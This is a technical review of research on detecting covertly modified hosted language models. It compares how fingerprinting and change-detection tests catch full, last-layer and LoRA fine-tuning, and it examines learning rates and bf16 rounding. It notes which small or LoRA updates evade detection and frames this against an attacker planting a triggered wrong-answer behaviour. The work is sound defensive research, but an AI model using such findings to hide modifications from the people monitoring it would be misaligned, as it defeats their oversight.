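Full fine-tuning has the highest detection rate in all ten rows of both papers. In RESF, LoRA's rate is 9 to 38 percentage points below that of last-layers fine-tuning in every row. In ESF, LoRA's rate is lower in six rows and higher in four. With both clean and poisoned data in ESF, last-layers fine-tuning is harder to detect than LoRA on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and LoRA is harder to detect on both LLaMA models. On Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral, the order changes between the clean and the poisoned data.

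The rates are less precise than their decimal places make them look. All the ESF rates are multiples of 0.2%, which fits the 500 trials that Bai and colleagues describe. With 500 trials, each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, not counting variation between modified models. The RESF rates seem to come from far fewer trials. Most of those for Qwen-2.5-0.5B are multiples of 1/66, such as 25/66 (37.88%), 39/66 (59.09%) and 52/66 (78.79%), but Hu and colleagues describe 100 fingerprints with ten evaluations each, which would give multiples of 0.1%. With 66 trials, the standard error is about 6 points, so the 11-point gap between last-layers fine-tuning and LoRA on LLaMA-3-8B with clean data could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for ten gaps in the same direction, averaging 24 points.

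The differences between scopes also depend on having sensitive prompts. When Hu and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-0.5B with unoptimized prompts, one prompt detected 23.74% of full, 15.32% of last-layers and 14.24% of LoRA modifications made with poisoned data. They also adapted two methods from image classifiers, sensitive-sample fingerprinting and PublicCheck. These detected between 11% and 15% of modifications in every case, and PublicCheck did slightly better on last-layers fine-tuning than on full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues say that both methods often flag unmodified language models too, so few of these detections may be real.

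### Why do ESF and RESF disagree about LoRA?

A labelling mistake in ESF could explain its disagreement with RESF. For poisoned data on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, ESF's main results give detection rates of 75.0% for LoRA and 47.6% for last-layers fine-tuning, but a smaller appendix table, which compares the first, second and third tokens of the answer, has these two numbers swapped. If the appendix table were right, LoRA would be harder to detect than last-layers fine-tuning in eight of the ten ESF rows, which is much closer to RESF. However, two other appendix tables also give 47.6% for the last three layers, and LoRA has the higher detection rate in all four settings of a separate experiment on sampling. The mistake is therefore probably in the smaller table, which would leave the disagreement unexplained.

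Differences in how the host samples its answers also don't explain why the two studies disagree. Bai and colleagues varied the number of tokens Qwen-2.5-0.5B could choose from, and last-layers fine-tuning stayed the hardest to detect throughout. Hu and colleagues made similar changes on the same model, and LoRA stayed the hardest to detect.

The prompts differ too, but the RESF ranking survives a change of prompts. Hu and colleagues tried leaving out each half of their objective:

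| RESF prompts chosen for | Full | Last three | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity only | 64.28% | 50.13% | 28.57% |
| Low entropy only | 42.85% | 35.16% | 16.13% |
| Both | 89.40% | 62.12% | 42.25% |

LoRA comes last in every row, even when the search ignores sensitivity. With ESF, even prompts optimized for all layers detected only 62.2% of last-layers modifications, while ordinary prompts detected 75.0% of LoRA modifications on the same model and data. Bai and colleagues didn't test the all-layer prompts on LoRA, where they might also have improved detection.

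The remaining possible difference is in the fine-tuned models themselves. Both papers also tested quantization, using the same software, bitsandbytes, on nominally the same models. Quantization involves no training, so these tests can't differ in learning rate or LoRA rank, which makes the averages over the five models a useful comparison.

| Modification | ESF, one fingerprint | RESF, one fingerprint | Difference |
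|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization | 70.4% | 75.8% | +5.5 |
| 8-bit quantization | 55.2% | 60.0% | +4.8 |
| Last three layers | 70.5% | 66.3% | −4.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 92.9% | 81.8% | −11.1 |
| LoRA | 70.6% | 42.0% | −28.6 |

RESF did slightly better than ESF on quantization but far worse on LoRA, which suggests that it isn't just a weaker test. The simplest explanation is that the LoRA updates in the RESF experiments were smaller than those in the ESF experiments, perhaps because of a lower learning rate or a different rank. A later section covers how much such choices affect detection.

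This is suggestive but not conclusive. Quantization makes small changes almost everywhere in the model, and RESF's prompts may suit scattered changes better than LoRA's concentrated ones. The averages also hide large differences between models. One fingerprint detected 8-bit quantization of Qwen-2.5-7B 43.4% of the time in ESF and 72.72% in RESF, but for LLaMA-3-8B the rates were 53.6% and 37.88%. When the last three layers were fine-tuned, ESF's detection rates were highest on LLaMA-3-8B (above 95%) and RESF's were lowest on it (50% to 59%), which the LoRA recipe cannot explain.

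Running both tests on the same fine-tuned models would settle most of this. Hu and colleagues did not include ESF among their baselines, so neither paper makes this comparison.

### What five fingerprints add

With five fingerprints, the differences between scopes almost disappear. ESF detected at least 99.6% of modifications at every scope and on every model. RESF detected at least 99.99% of full and last-layers fine-tuning, and between 96.39% and 99.99% of LoRA. After only ten steps of fine-tuning on poisoned data, which the abstract links to LoRA, RESF detected the change 37.65% of the time with one fingerprint and 98.80% of the time with five.

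Using more prompts is bound to improve detection somewhat, because a modification that barely affects one prompt may strongly affect another. There is good evidence that adding new prompts helps more than repeating an old one. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues found that sampling five prompts ten times each worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times.

ESF also chooses prompts that complement one another. It picks the first at random, then repeatedly adds the prompt whose internal vector is farthest from those of the prompts already chosen. Bai and colleagues tested this on Qwen-2.5-0.5B after fine-tuning its last three layers on poisoned data. One prompt detected 47.6% of the modifications, and two prompts chosen by ESF's method detected 88.2%. Two prompts that succeeded or failed independently of each other would detect 72.5% (1 − 0.524²), so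 choosing complementary prompts helped.

Two prompts picked at random detected only 61.6%, which is less than expected if their detections were independent. On any single modified model, random picks from the same pool should do at least as well as independence on average. They can fall short only if the modified models differ from one another, so that the second prompt is likely to miss the same models as the first. To produce this shortfall, the detection rates of the ten modified models would need a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points. An average over ten such models is uncertain by roughly 10 points, and a difference between two such averages by nearly 15. If the other ESF rows vary as much, most of the gaps between LoRA and last-layers fine-tuning in that paper are small enough to be due to chance. Separate results for the ten models would show whether this is so, but Bai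 and colleagues do not report them.

### Do RESF's five-fingerprint rates add up?

RESF improves more from one fingerprint to five than its description can explain. Hu and colleagues say they select the five at random, with no step for choosing complementary prompts. The obvious way to combine them is to flag the model if any of the five raises an alarm. If the fingerprints act independently and each detects a share p of modifications, the five should together detect a share 1 − (1 − p)⁵. The same formula applies to false alarms.

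The table compares this prediction with the reported rates for LoRA on clean data. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Detection: one | Five, predicted | Five, reported | False alarms: one | Five, predicted | Five, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 37.88 | 90.7 | 98.78 | 1.52 | 7.4 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 37.05 | 90.1 | 98.07 | 0.63 | 3.1 | 0.33 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64.12 | 99.4 | 99.99 | 0.68 | 3.4 | 0.46 |
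| LLaMA-3-8B | 39.47 | 91.9 | 99.04 | 0.77 | 3.8 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.01 | 85.5 | 97.78 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 0.01 |

The reported detection rates are all higher than predicted, including for LoRA on poisoned data. For the first row, it would take about nine independent fingerprints to reach 98.78%.

Dropping the independence assumption barely raises the expected five-prompt detection rate. Suppose 38 of the 100 prompts always detect a particular modified model and the other 62 never do. Five random prompts would then miss it only if all five came from the 62. That happens 8.6% of the time, so the detection rate would be 91.4%. No other distribution of sensitivity across the pool gives a higher figure at the same single-prompt rate, and differences between modified models only lower it. Sampling error isn't a convincing explanation either, because the true single-prompt rate would have to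 be about 59% instead of 37.88%, and a similar error would have to recur across many rows.

In RESF, the false positive rate falls on all five models as prompts are added. This is inconsistent with a rule that flags a model after a single alarm. Under that rule, each added prompt gives an unmodified model another chance to be flagged, so the rate cannot fall.

Requiring more than one alarm would reduce both false positives and detection. If the alarms were independent, requiring at least two out of five would detect about 62% of the LoRA modifications in the first row, and requiring at least three would detect about 28%. A test that pooled all the answers from the five prompts into a single statistic could improve both rates, since it would use up to 500 answers. Hu and colleagues may have done this, but their paper gives no rule for combining fingerprints, and the pseudocode in its appendix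 tests only a single prompt.

ESF has a smaller version of the same problem. Bai and colleagues do state that any alarm flags the model. Yet when the host could choose among 100 tokens, they report 11.2% false positives with one prompt and 2.8% with five. Since the first of the five is a random prompt too, the rate with five should be at least 11.2%, and about 45% if the prompts were independent. The discrepancy affects only hosts that sample more widely than the recording allowed, because ESF's other false positive rates are zero, as its design implies.

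The single-fingerprint rates are the safer basis for comparing scopes until someone publishes the missing rule or repeats the experiment. The five-fingerprint results still support the weaker claim that testing with several prompts detects most of these modifications. Even the predicted rates for RESF are above 85%, and ESF reaches 99.6% or more with a selection method that could plausibly produce such rates.

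### More tokens per answer

A tester can also get more from each prompt by checking more than the first token of the answer. In RESF, Hu and colleagues add a token by appending the model's most likely first token to the prompt and optimizing the next position in the same way. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B with poisoned data, the rates for one fingerprint were as follows.

| Tokens checked | Full | Last three | LoRA |
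|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.40% | 62.12% | 42.25% |
| 2 | 93.24% | 78.61% | 56.23% |
| 3 | 95.57% | 86.23% | 68.87% |

The detection gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA shrinks from 47 to 27 points, partly because detection of full fine-tuning had little room to improve. Each extra token requires another round of optimization when the owner prepares the fingerprint.

ESF had similar gains for last-layers fine-tuning, the only scope for which Bai and colleagues report them. Checking three tokens instead of one raised the detection rate with a single fingerprint from 47.6% to 62.4% on Qwen-2.5-0.5B and from 82.4% to 98.8% on LLaMA-3.2-1B. The gain comes from checking the tokens together. The third token alone was slightly worse for detection than the first, because it depends on the two tokens before it and so has more possible values even in an unmodified model.

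### How the host's sampling settings change the result

Sampling settings can affect detection as much as scope does. In ESF, Bai and colleagues kept the recorded list at 50 tokens and varied how widely the modified Qwen-2.5-0.5B could sample. The model sampled from its *k* most likely tokens (top-k) and, within those, from the smallest group that covered a given share of the probability (top-p).

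| Host's setting | Full | Last three | LoRA | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 tokens, 70% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Top 20 tokens, 80% | 95.2% | 90.0% | 92.4% | 0% |
| Top 50 tokens, 92% | 91.4% | 59.8% | 70.4% | 0% |
| Top 100 tokens, 95% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 62.2% | 11.2% |

With the narrowest sampling, a single query detected more than 98% of modifications at every scope, and the gap between scopes was about one percentage point. The gap grew to 32 points with the widest sampling. In the paper's main results, the detection rates on the same data were 92.2%, 47.6% and 75.0%. The paper does not say which sampling setting produced these results, and none of the four settings gives those three rates.

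Surprisingly, narrower sampling made small updates easier to detect. To be detected, an update must move a token from outside the reference model's top 50 into the group from which the modified model samples. Narrowing that group means the token has to rise further, which should make detection harder. The result implies that, on these prompts, the modified model's few most likely tokens were nearly all from outside the reference model's top 50, while the tokens further down its list were often from inside it. Even LoRA must then have changed the answers to ESF's prompts drastically. Bai and colleagues do not publish the token probabilities from before and after fine-tuning that would confirm this.

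RESF does not show the same pattern, so less random sampling does not always make a modified model easier to detect. When Hu and colleagues limited the host to its top 20 tokens instead of its top 100, detection of LoRA rose from 37.88% to 45.12%, but detection of full fine-tuning rose only 2 points and that of last-layers fine-tuning 3. Changing the top-p setting made no consistent difference. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 or 0.1 made detection worse, although the detection rate with five fingerprints was still above 84.73% at 0.1. RESF's prompts tend to have one token that is much more likely than the rest, and at a low temperature the model returns it almost every time, which leaves the shape check with little to compare.

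Higher temperatures cause the opposite problem, false alarms. An unmodified Qwen-2.5-0.5B produced them in 0.03% of tests at a temperature of 0.1, 1.53% at the recorded temperature of 0.7, and 2.12% at 1.0. RESF is designed to correct for temperature, but a test without such a correction could easily flag a new setting as a new model. In *DistDNA*, Hu and colleagues measured how far the answers of 41 checkpoints moved when the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.8, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average was 0.975, slightly more than the 0.943 between different models from the same family.

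### Newer and larger models

No 2026 study appears to repeat the three-way comparison. The closest is *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, in which Chauvin and colleagues tested nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, including newer ones such as Gemma-3-1B and Phi-4-mini. They fine-tuned all the weights or used LoRA, but did not train only the last layers. Their method, B3IT, sends border inputs and compares the answers over time. Using five prompts with three samples each, it reached an average ROC AUC of 0.9 across fine-tuning, pruning and random noise, and 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning. These scores can't be compared with the ESF and RESF detection rates, and Chauvin and colleagues did not run either method as a baseline.

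Nobody has tested all three scopes on a model with more than 8 billion weights. Across the sizes that ESF and RESF cover, model size has no clear effect on detection. ESF detected LoRA most often on LLaMA-3-8B, the largest model it tested, while RESF detected it most often on LLaMA-3.2-1B, one of its smallest. These results give little basis for predicting detection rates on a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

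## Why does LoRA escape detection more often than full fine-tuning?

With one fingerprint, RESF detected LoRA about half as often as full fine-tuning. Smaller updates could explain that gap, but neither the RESF paper nor the ESF paper reports how far each kind of training moved the weights. In an appendix to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues report that LoRA's updates to one model were much smaller than those of full fine-tuning, which they attribute to LoRA's low rank. Their measurements support the idea that update size affects detection, but the low-rank explanation is weaker because the training recipe would have made LoRA's updates small anyway.

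### A test that needs only one token

Log-probability tracking (LT) works on hosts that return log probabilities. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for a single token of output, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The tester repeats this, ten times in the main experiments, and then collects a second set of responses from the same host at a later date or from another host.

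Two responses may list different tokens, because each covers only the top few. If a response omits a token that another response lists, LT gives that token the lowest log probability in the response that omits it, since the true value cannot be higher.

LT then averages each token's log probability within each set and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic S is the mean of these differences over all tokens. In the earlier three-token example, raising the second logit by 0.1 moves the three log probabilities by about 0.025, 0.075 and 0.025, so S is 0.042.

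Whether 0.042 is large depends on how much the log probabilities vary when nothing has changed. LT pools the 20 responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 responses into two groups of ten. If the change separates the two sets cleanly, only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped reach the observed S, so the p-value can be as low as about 0.00001.

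### What TinyChange found

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change a test can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, including pruned and noisy ones. The fine-tuned versions were trained for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. The conversations are single exchanges between real users and GPT-4, chosen because they resemble what the models already produce, which makes the resulting changes hard to spot.

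The experiments used five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, each trained with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The LoRA versions used rank 8 on the four attention matrices in each layer. Both methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Training and testing used bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

They compared LT with two tests that use only the model's text output. One was Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing, with 25 prompts and 50-token answers. The other compared accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. For each altered model, they ran 1,000 comparisons between the original and the altered version, and another 1,000 of the original with itself as a baseline. They also mixed the LT prompts with random traffic, because other requests in a batch can slightly shift a model's log probabilities.

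Averaged over every kind of change, LT reached an ROC AUC of 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. LT could detect even one step of full fine-tuning, but LoRA was hard to detect with all three tests. Chauvin and colleagues say LoRA is the only kind of change for which LT may not have outperformed the other two. They plot the LoRA results as curves but don't give an AUC.

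The three methods use different evidence (log probabilities, long answers and accuracy), yet all of them were poor at detecting the same modified models, so it is unlikely that LoRA evades only one style of test. But those models shared a training recipe, and the pattern would have been the same if that recipe had only a weak effect on them.

### Do border inputs catch LoRA?

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues extended the benchmark to 4,096 training steps and used it to test B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). B3IT uses border inputs, which are prompts whose top tokens are nearly tied. To find them, the tester sends short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps any that return more than one answer. Out of 20,000 candidate prompts per model, between 105 and 1,182 passed.

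Exact ties between logits should almost never happen, but Chauvin and colleagues saw many. They attribute the ties to limited numerical precision and small variations between runs. In bf16, for example, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two slightly different logits can round to the same number.

The tester samples each border input 50 times for reference and later takes three new samples. The test compares the two sets using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies. If a prompt originally returns two tokens equally often and a change in the weights makes it return only one, the distance is 0.5. An unmodified model also has a 25% chance of returning the same token three times in a row, so one prompt is not enough. With five such prompts, the average distance for an unmodified model reaches 0.5 only if this happens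 on all five, which has a probability of about 0.1%.

B3IT's AUC of 0.87 after one training step is for full fine-tuning. The LoRA results appear only as curves in an appendix, again with no numbers in the text, so they are not enough to conclude that B3IT solves the LoRA problem. Chauvin writes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that any change in the model is likely to move the border. That seems right for changes larger than the run-to-run variation. If an update shifts the logits by much less than that variation, the tied tokens will keep alternating almost as before.

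### How far did each method move the weights?

Chauvin and colleagues give the following distances between the original and fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Training steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full ÷ LoRA | Full ÷ LoRA if the figures are squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 3,000 | 55 |
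| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,400 | 37 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 | 16 |

The last column is there because the appendix calls these figures L2 distances, but they look more like squared distances. For full fine-tuning, the figure grows about 270-fold between 1 and 256 steps. A distance could grow that much only if nearly every step moved the weights in the same direction, which is implausible when each step uses a different conversation. Steps in unrelated directions would multiply the distance by about √256, or 16, and its square by 256. The LoRA figure grows about 3,300-fold, which is more than a distance could grow over 256 equal steps even in a single direction, although rounding could have hidden some of the early growth.

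The absolute sizes also suggest that the figures are squares. The appendix that lists the training settings omits the optimizer, but most people fine-tune language models with Adam or a variant of it. Adam's first step moves each trained parameter by about the learning rate, almost regardless of gradient size. Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 494 million weights, so moving each by 10⁻⁶ gives a distance of 10⁻⁶ × √494,000,000, or about 0.022.

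Rounding reduces the distance the weights actually move. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) compared training directly in bf16 with training that also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and 40 steps. Direct bf16 training moved the weights a tenth as far as the other method did at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and half as far at 5 × 10⁻⁶. At a rate between those two, the one-step distance should therefore be between 0.002 and 0.011. The reported distance, 0.000013, is at least 170 times smaller than the bottom of that range, but its square root, 0.0036, falls within the range.

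The code that Chauvin and colleagues released would show whether they took the square root. Until someone checks, the ratios of 3,000 and 250 are best treated as upper figures, with 55 and 16 more likely. LoRA's update is much smaller either way, but how much is left to explain depends heavily on which ratios are right.

### Does low rank explain the smaller updates?

Chauvin and colleagues explain the difference using the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The squared size of the matrix is the sum of the squared singular values. The best rank-8 approximation keeps the eight strongest directions and drops the rest, so it cannot be larger than the original. If LoRA's update approximates this truncated version of the full update, it must also be smaller than the full update.

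The mathematics is right, but it limits how much truncation can matter. Qwen2.5-0.5B has a hidden width of 896, so its query and output matrices have 896 singular values each. Truncation removes the most when these are all equal. Keeping eight of them then preserves 8/896 of the squared size, which reduces the size by a factor of √112, or about 10.6. For the key and value matrices, which have only 128 rows, the largest possible reduction is a factor of 4. If the singular values are unequal, the eight largest account for a larger share of the squared size, so truncation removes less.

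LoRA also trained only the attention matrices, which hold about 44 million of the model's 494 million weights. If full fine-tuning moves every weight by a similar amount, leaving out the other 450 million divides the size of the update by √(494/44), or about 3.4. Together with truncation, this reduces the update's size by a factor of at most about 35.

If the table holds true distances, a factor of at least 85 remains unexplained after one step, and a factor of 7 after 256 steps. If it holds squared distances, truncation and placement could in principle explain all of the 16-fold gap at 256 steps and most of the 55-fold gap at one step. But the full update would have to be almost equally strong in hundreds of directions, which seems unlikely from one conversation. The plain gradient of a matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per token, so a conversation of 50 tokens gives it at most 50 directions,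 though Adam's rescaling can add more.

The weaker step is the assumption that LoRA approximates the best truncation. LoRA training never computes the full update, so it cannot select the update's eight strongest directions. With a single step of plain gradient descent, the update to W is the full gradient step multiplied by AᵀA. The matrix A is still random at that point, so LoRA keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in eight random directions, and rescales it by an amount that depends on the size of A's entries. Neither the directions nor the scale depends on the singular values of the full update.

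The argument in the appendix also focuses on the matrices of an MLP (feed-forward) layer. LoRA did not change those matrices in the experiment.

### Starting from zero at the same learning rate

LoRA's initialization gives a more direct explanation. B starts at zero, so A receives no gradient until B changes, and the first training step can change the product BA only through B.

Consider one Adam step at the shared learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In full fine-tuning, each weight moves by about 10⁻⁶. In LoRA, each entry of B moves by about 10⁻⁶, but its effect on the weights is multiplied by A. A common implementation fills A with random numbers between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. For 896 inputs, that range is −0.033 to 0.033. At rank 8, the change in each weight is the sum of eight such numbers, each multiplied by plus or minus 10⁻⁶. Its typical size is

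10⁻⁶ × √(8 / (3 × 896)) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁸

This is 18 times smaller than the change in full fine-tuning. Multiplying by the factor of 3.4 for attention-only placement gives about 61, close to the 55 in the last column of the table. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation ignores rounding, which shrinks both updates. Still, the calculation accounts for a gap of the right size without assuming that LoRA approximates anything.

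In this calculation, the size of LoRA's first update grows with the square root of the rank, provided α is raised to match. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 would therefore double the update, but so would doubling the learning rate at rank 8. Anyone fine-tuning a model can do either, so the small update is due as much to the training recipe as to the rank.

People do train LoRA at higher learning rates than full fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) searched for the best rates in two families of models, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The best rate for LoRA was about 10⁻³ at every size, typically around 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, although the paper notes that its data do not determine this multiple precisely. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a smaller text classifier to recognize unsafe prompts. Accuracy peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁵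 for LoRA, ten times the rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ at which it peaked for full fine-tuning. *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found the best LoRA rate for LLaMA-2-7B near 2 × 10⁻⁴.

TinyChange's rate of 10⁻⁶ is therefore 50 to 1,000 times lower than the best rates for LoRA in these experiments, and roughly 5 to 30 times lower than the best rates for full fine-tuning. A low rate makes sense in a benchmark of deliberately tiny changes, but using the same one for both methods limits LoRA much more than full fine-tuning.

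If update size grows in proportion to the learning rate, giving LoRA a fairer rate, 10 to 33 times higher, would cut a 55-fold gap in update size to between 5.5-fold and 1.7-fold. At 256 steps, the 10-fold increase would cut a 16-fold gap to 1.6-fold, and the 33-fold increase would make LoRA's update twice as large as that of full fine-tuning. If the table's figures are instead true distances, LoRA's update at 256 steps would still be smaller, by a factor of about 8 to 25.

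No fixed ratio relates the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) shows that the best learning rate for LoRA depends on the starting values of A and B and on the factor that multiplies BA. When A starts with random values and the multiplier is 1, theory predicts that the best learning rate falls as one over the square root of the rank. With a multiplier of one over the rank, it predicts that the best learning rate does not depend on the rank. When B starts with random values instead and the multiplier is 1, for most models the best learning rate for LoRA is close to that for full fine-tuning. How fair it is to compare the two methods at the same learning rate therefore depends heavily on the LoRA setup.

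Researchers who compare the accuracy of training methods already know that the choice of learning rate can distort the results. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) tunes the rate separately for each variant of LoRA because each has a different starting point or update rule. In the classifier experiment in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, the rates fixed in advance for LoRA and full fine-tuning were both four times too high. At those rates, LoRA scored 3.4 percentage points below its best and full fine-tuning only 0.2 below. A comparison using only those rates would have overstated LoRA's disadvantage. Comparisons of detectability also need to account for learning rate, but so far they have not.

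The ESF results fit this explanation. Bai and colleagues trained for about ten times as many steps as the longest run in the original TinyChange, at ten times the learning rate, and ESF detected LoRA as often as last-layers fine-tuning. A larger LoRA update should be easier to detect, but the comparison is weak evidence because ESF also uses a different test and specially chosen prompts.

### What rounding removes

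Rounding weights to bf16 can erase small changes to them. The gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the number, and near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, it is 0.00012. Adding 0.000001 to such a weight and rounding to the nearest bf16 value therefore gives back the original weight.

According to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), rounding removes any change smaller than 1/512 of the weight and some changes up to 1/256 of it. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, an ordinary Adam step can move only weights smaller than about 0.0005. In that paper's experiments on robot-control models, 96% to 99.95% of individual weight changes disappeared at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. In the 40-step test from *What a Weight Update Buys*, 93% of the weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B were bit-for-bit identical after training at 5 × 10⁻⁶, and 99% at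 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Updates too small to change a bf16 weight can still take effect later if the training software keeps a master copy of the weights in a 32-bit format (fp32), as many systems do. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that small updates add up in the master copy until the bf16 weight changes. Without a master copy, every step starts from the rounded weight, so the lost updates never accumulate. TinyChange applied its updates in bf16, so its full fine-tuning probably lost most of them this way.

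In LoRA, B starts at zero, where bf16 can represent very small numbers, so steps of 10⁻⁶ accumulate during training. Rounding discards small changes if the host later merges the adapter and stores the result in bf16. After one step, the typical change of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ is about 1,100 times too small to move a weight of 0.02. Only weights with a magnitude below about 0.00003 could change, or roughly one in a thousand if the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02.

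Even after 256 steps that all push B the same way, the typical change would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, still too small to move a weight of 0.02. But as B grew, the merge would change more of the smaller weights. This could explain why LoRA starts to catch up in the table, since its small steps accumulate in B before the merge, whereas full fine-tuning in plain bf16 rounds away most of its steps one at a time. A host that keeps the adapter separate avoids this loss in the weights, though the model's internal calculations still involve rounding.

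A tester can detect only the changes that remain in the model the host runs. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives an extreme example in which Qwen3-1.7B was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. One training step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ raised the model's score on 64 logic puzzles from 0.17 to 0.84 when it ran in fp32, but the same step rounded to bf16 left the score unchanged.

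That example is also a reason not to treat every tiny update as harmless. A change of a millionth per weight transformed the model's behaviour because it was coordinated across more than a billion weights. Size predicts fairly well how hard an update is to detect when comparing updates from similar training, such as those within each TinyChange scale, but much less well when comparing updates from different methods.

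### Equal size can still mean unequal effects

LoRA might still be harder to detect even if a tester corrected for all of this and compared a LoRA update with a full update of exactly the same size. An earlier section showed that rank makes no difference to the average shift if the inputs point in random directions, but real inputs don't. LoRA's updates may line up with real inputs less well than full updates do, at least early in training.

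LoRA escapes detection more often because its A matrix hardly changes at such a low learning rate. In 256 steps at a rate of 10⁻⁶, an entry of A can change by at most about 0.00026, compared with a typical starting value of 0.02. LoRA therefore acts on each weight matrix almost entirely through eight randomly initialized input directions, whereas full fine-tuning takes its input directions from the training text.

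Suppose a full fine-tuning update to a single matrix has one input direction, which matches a training example. If a test prompt's input has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with that example, the matrix's output shifts by 0.5 times the update size times the input's length. For a LoRA update of equal size in random directions, the typical factor is 1/√896, or 0.033, instead of 0.5, so the shift is 15 times smaller. The 0.5 is illustrative, but inputs to the same layer often share a component, so full fine-tuning likely produces a somewhat larger shift. This difference should shrink as LoRA's A matrix learns, which happens faster at the learning rates people normally use for LoRA.

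None of the detection papers has measured whether LoRA is still harder to detect than full fine-tuning when the two methods' updates are equally large, but this would be worth testing.

### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

TinyChange uses the same number of steps and the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, but it doesn't control the size of the updates, which can differ by a factor of 16 or more. Its results therefore show which method is easier to detect when someone applies the same low-learning-rate recipe to both, but they cannot show that LoRA is harder to detect because of its scope.

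To isolate the effect of scope, an experimenter must compare LoRA and full fine-tuning updates of the same size. Matching sizes is easy with LoRA, because increasing α after training scales up the whole update without another training run. The experimenter should measure the size in the weights the host will serve, after merging and rounding. But a rescaled update may no longer do anything useful, so the comparison could be between a working fine-tune and a broken model.

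For security, comparing scopes at the same behavioural effect is more informative. An attacker wants a model that does something, such as giving a wrong answer when a trigger appears, and will train until it does. The experimenter would tune the learning rate for each scope, stop each run at the same success rate, and then compare detection. Chauvin and colleagues do not report what their LoRA models learned. At a thousandth of a normal learning rate, the models may have learned very little, in which case failing to detect them would do the defender little harm.

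The experimenter should measure that effect on different prompts from those in the detection test. The signal-to-noise ratio on the test prompts determines how well the best test can do, so matching the models on those prompts would make them equally detectable by construction.

Last-layers fine-tuning needs its own learning rate too. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained only the last *k* blocks, or layers, of a model and found that the best rate rises as *k* falls. The rise is roughly proportional to 1/√k with ordinary bf16 rounding, and to 1/k with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that small changes survive on average. Going from 24 trained layers to three would therefore multiply the best rate by about 2.8 with ordinary rounding and by about 8 with stochastic rounding. An experiment that uses one rate for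 all three scopes would give last-layers fine-tuning, like LoRA, a smaller update than it would normally get in practice.

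## Does changing more layers make a modification easier to detect?

ESF and RESF both detected full fine-tuning more often than fine-tuning of the last three layers. This may be because full fine-tuning changes more layers, or because it makes a larger total update at the same learning rate. In the simplest theory, the number of layers has no effect if the total update size is equal. Neither study can test this, because both always use three layers when they fine-tune only part of the model.

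### Number, position and size

A modification that changes fewer layers can still be larger in total. Suppose one host changes all 32 layers of a model, with an update of size 0.01 in each, and another changes only the last three, with an update of size 0.05 in each. Squared sizes add up across layers, so the total update has size 0.01 × √32 ≈ 0.057 for the first host and 0.05 × √3 ≈ 0.087 for the second.

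The effect on the output also depends on which layers change. Let ρᵢ be the size of the update to layer i, and let gᵢ be the typical shift in the logits per unit of update in that layer. If the shifts caused by different layers point in unrelated directions, then

average squared shift = Σ gᵢ² ρᵢ²

The sum has one term for each changed layer. The layer's position determines gᵢ, and training determines ρᵢ.

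This formula follows from definitions in the ESF paper, although it does not appear there in this form. Bai and colleagues define a model's overall sensitivity as the square root of the sum of the squared layer sensitivities. They model tampering as random noise, for which gᵢ is the layer's sensitivity divided by the square root of its number of weights.

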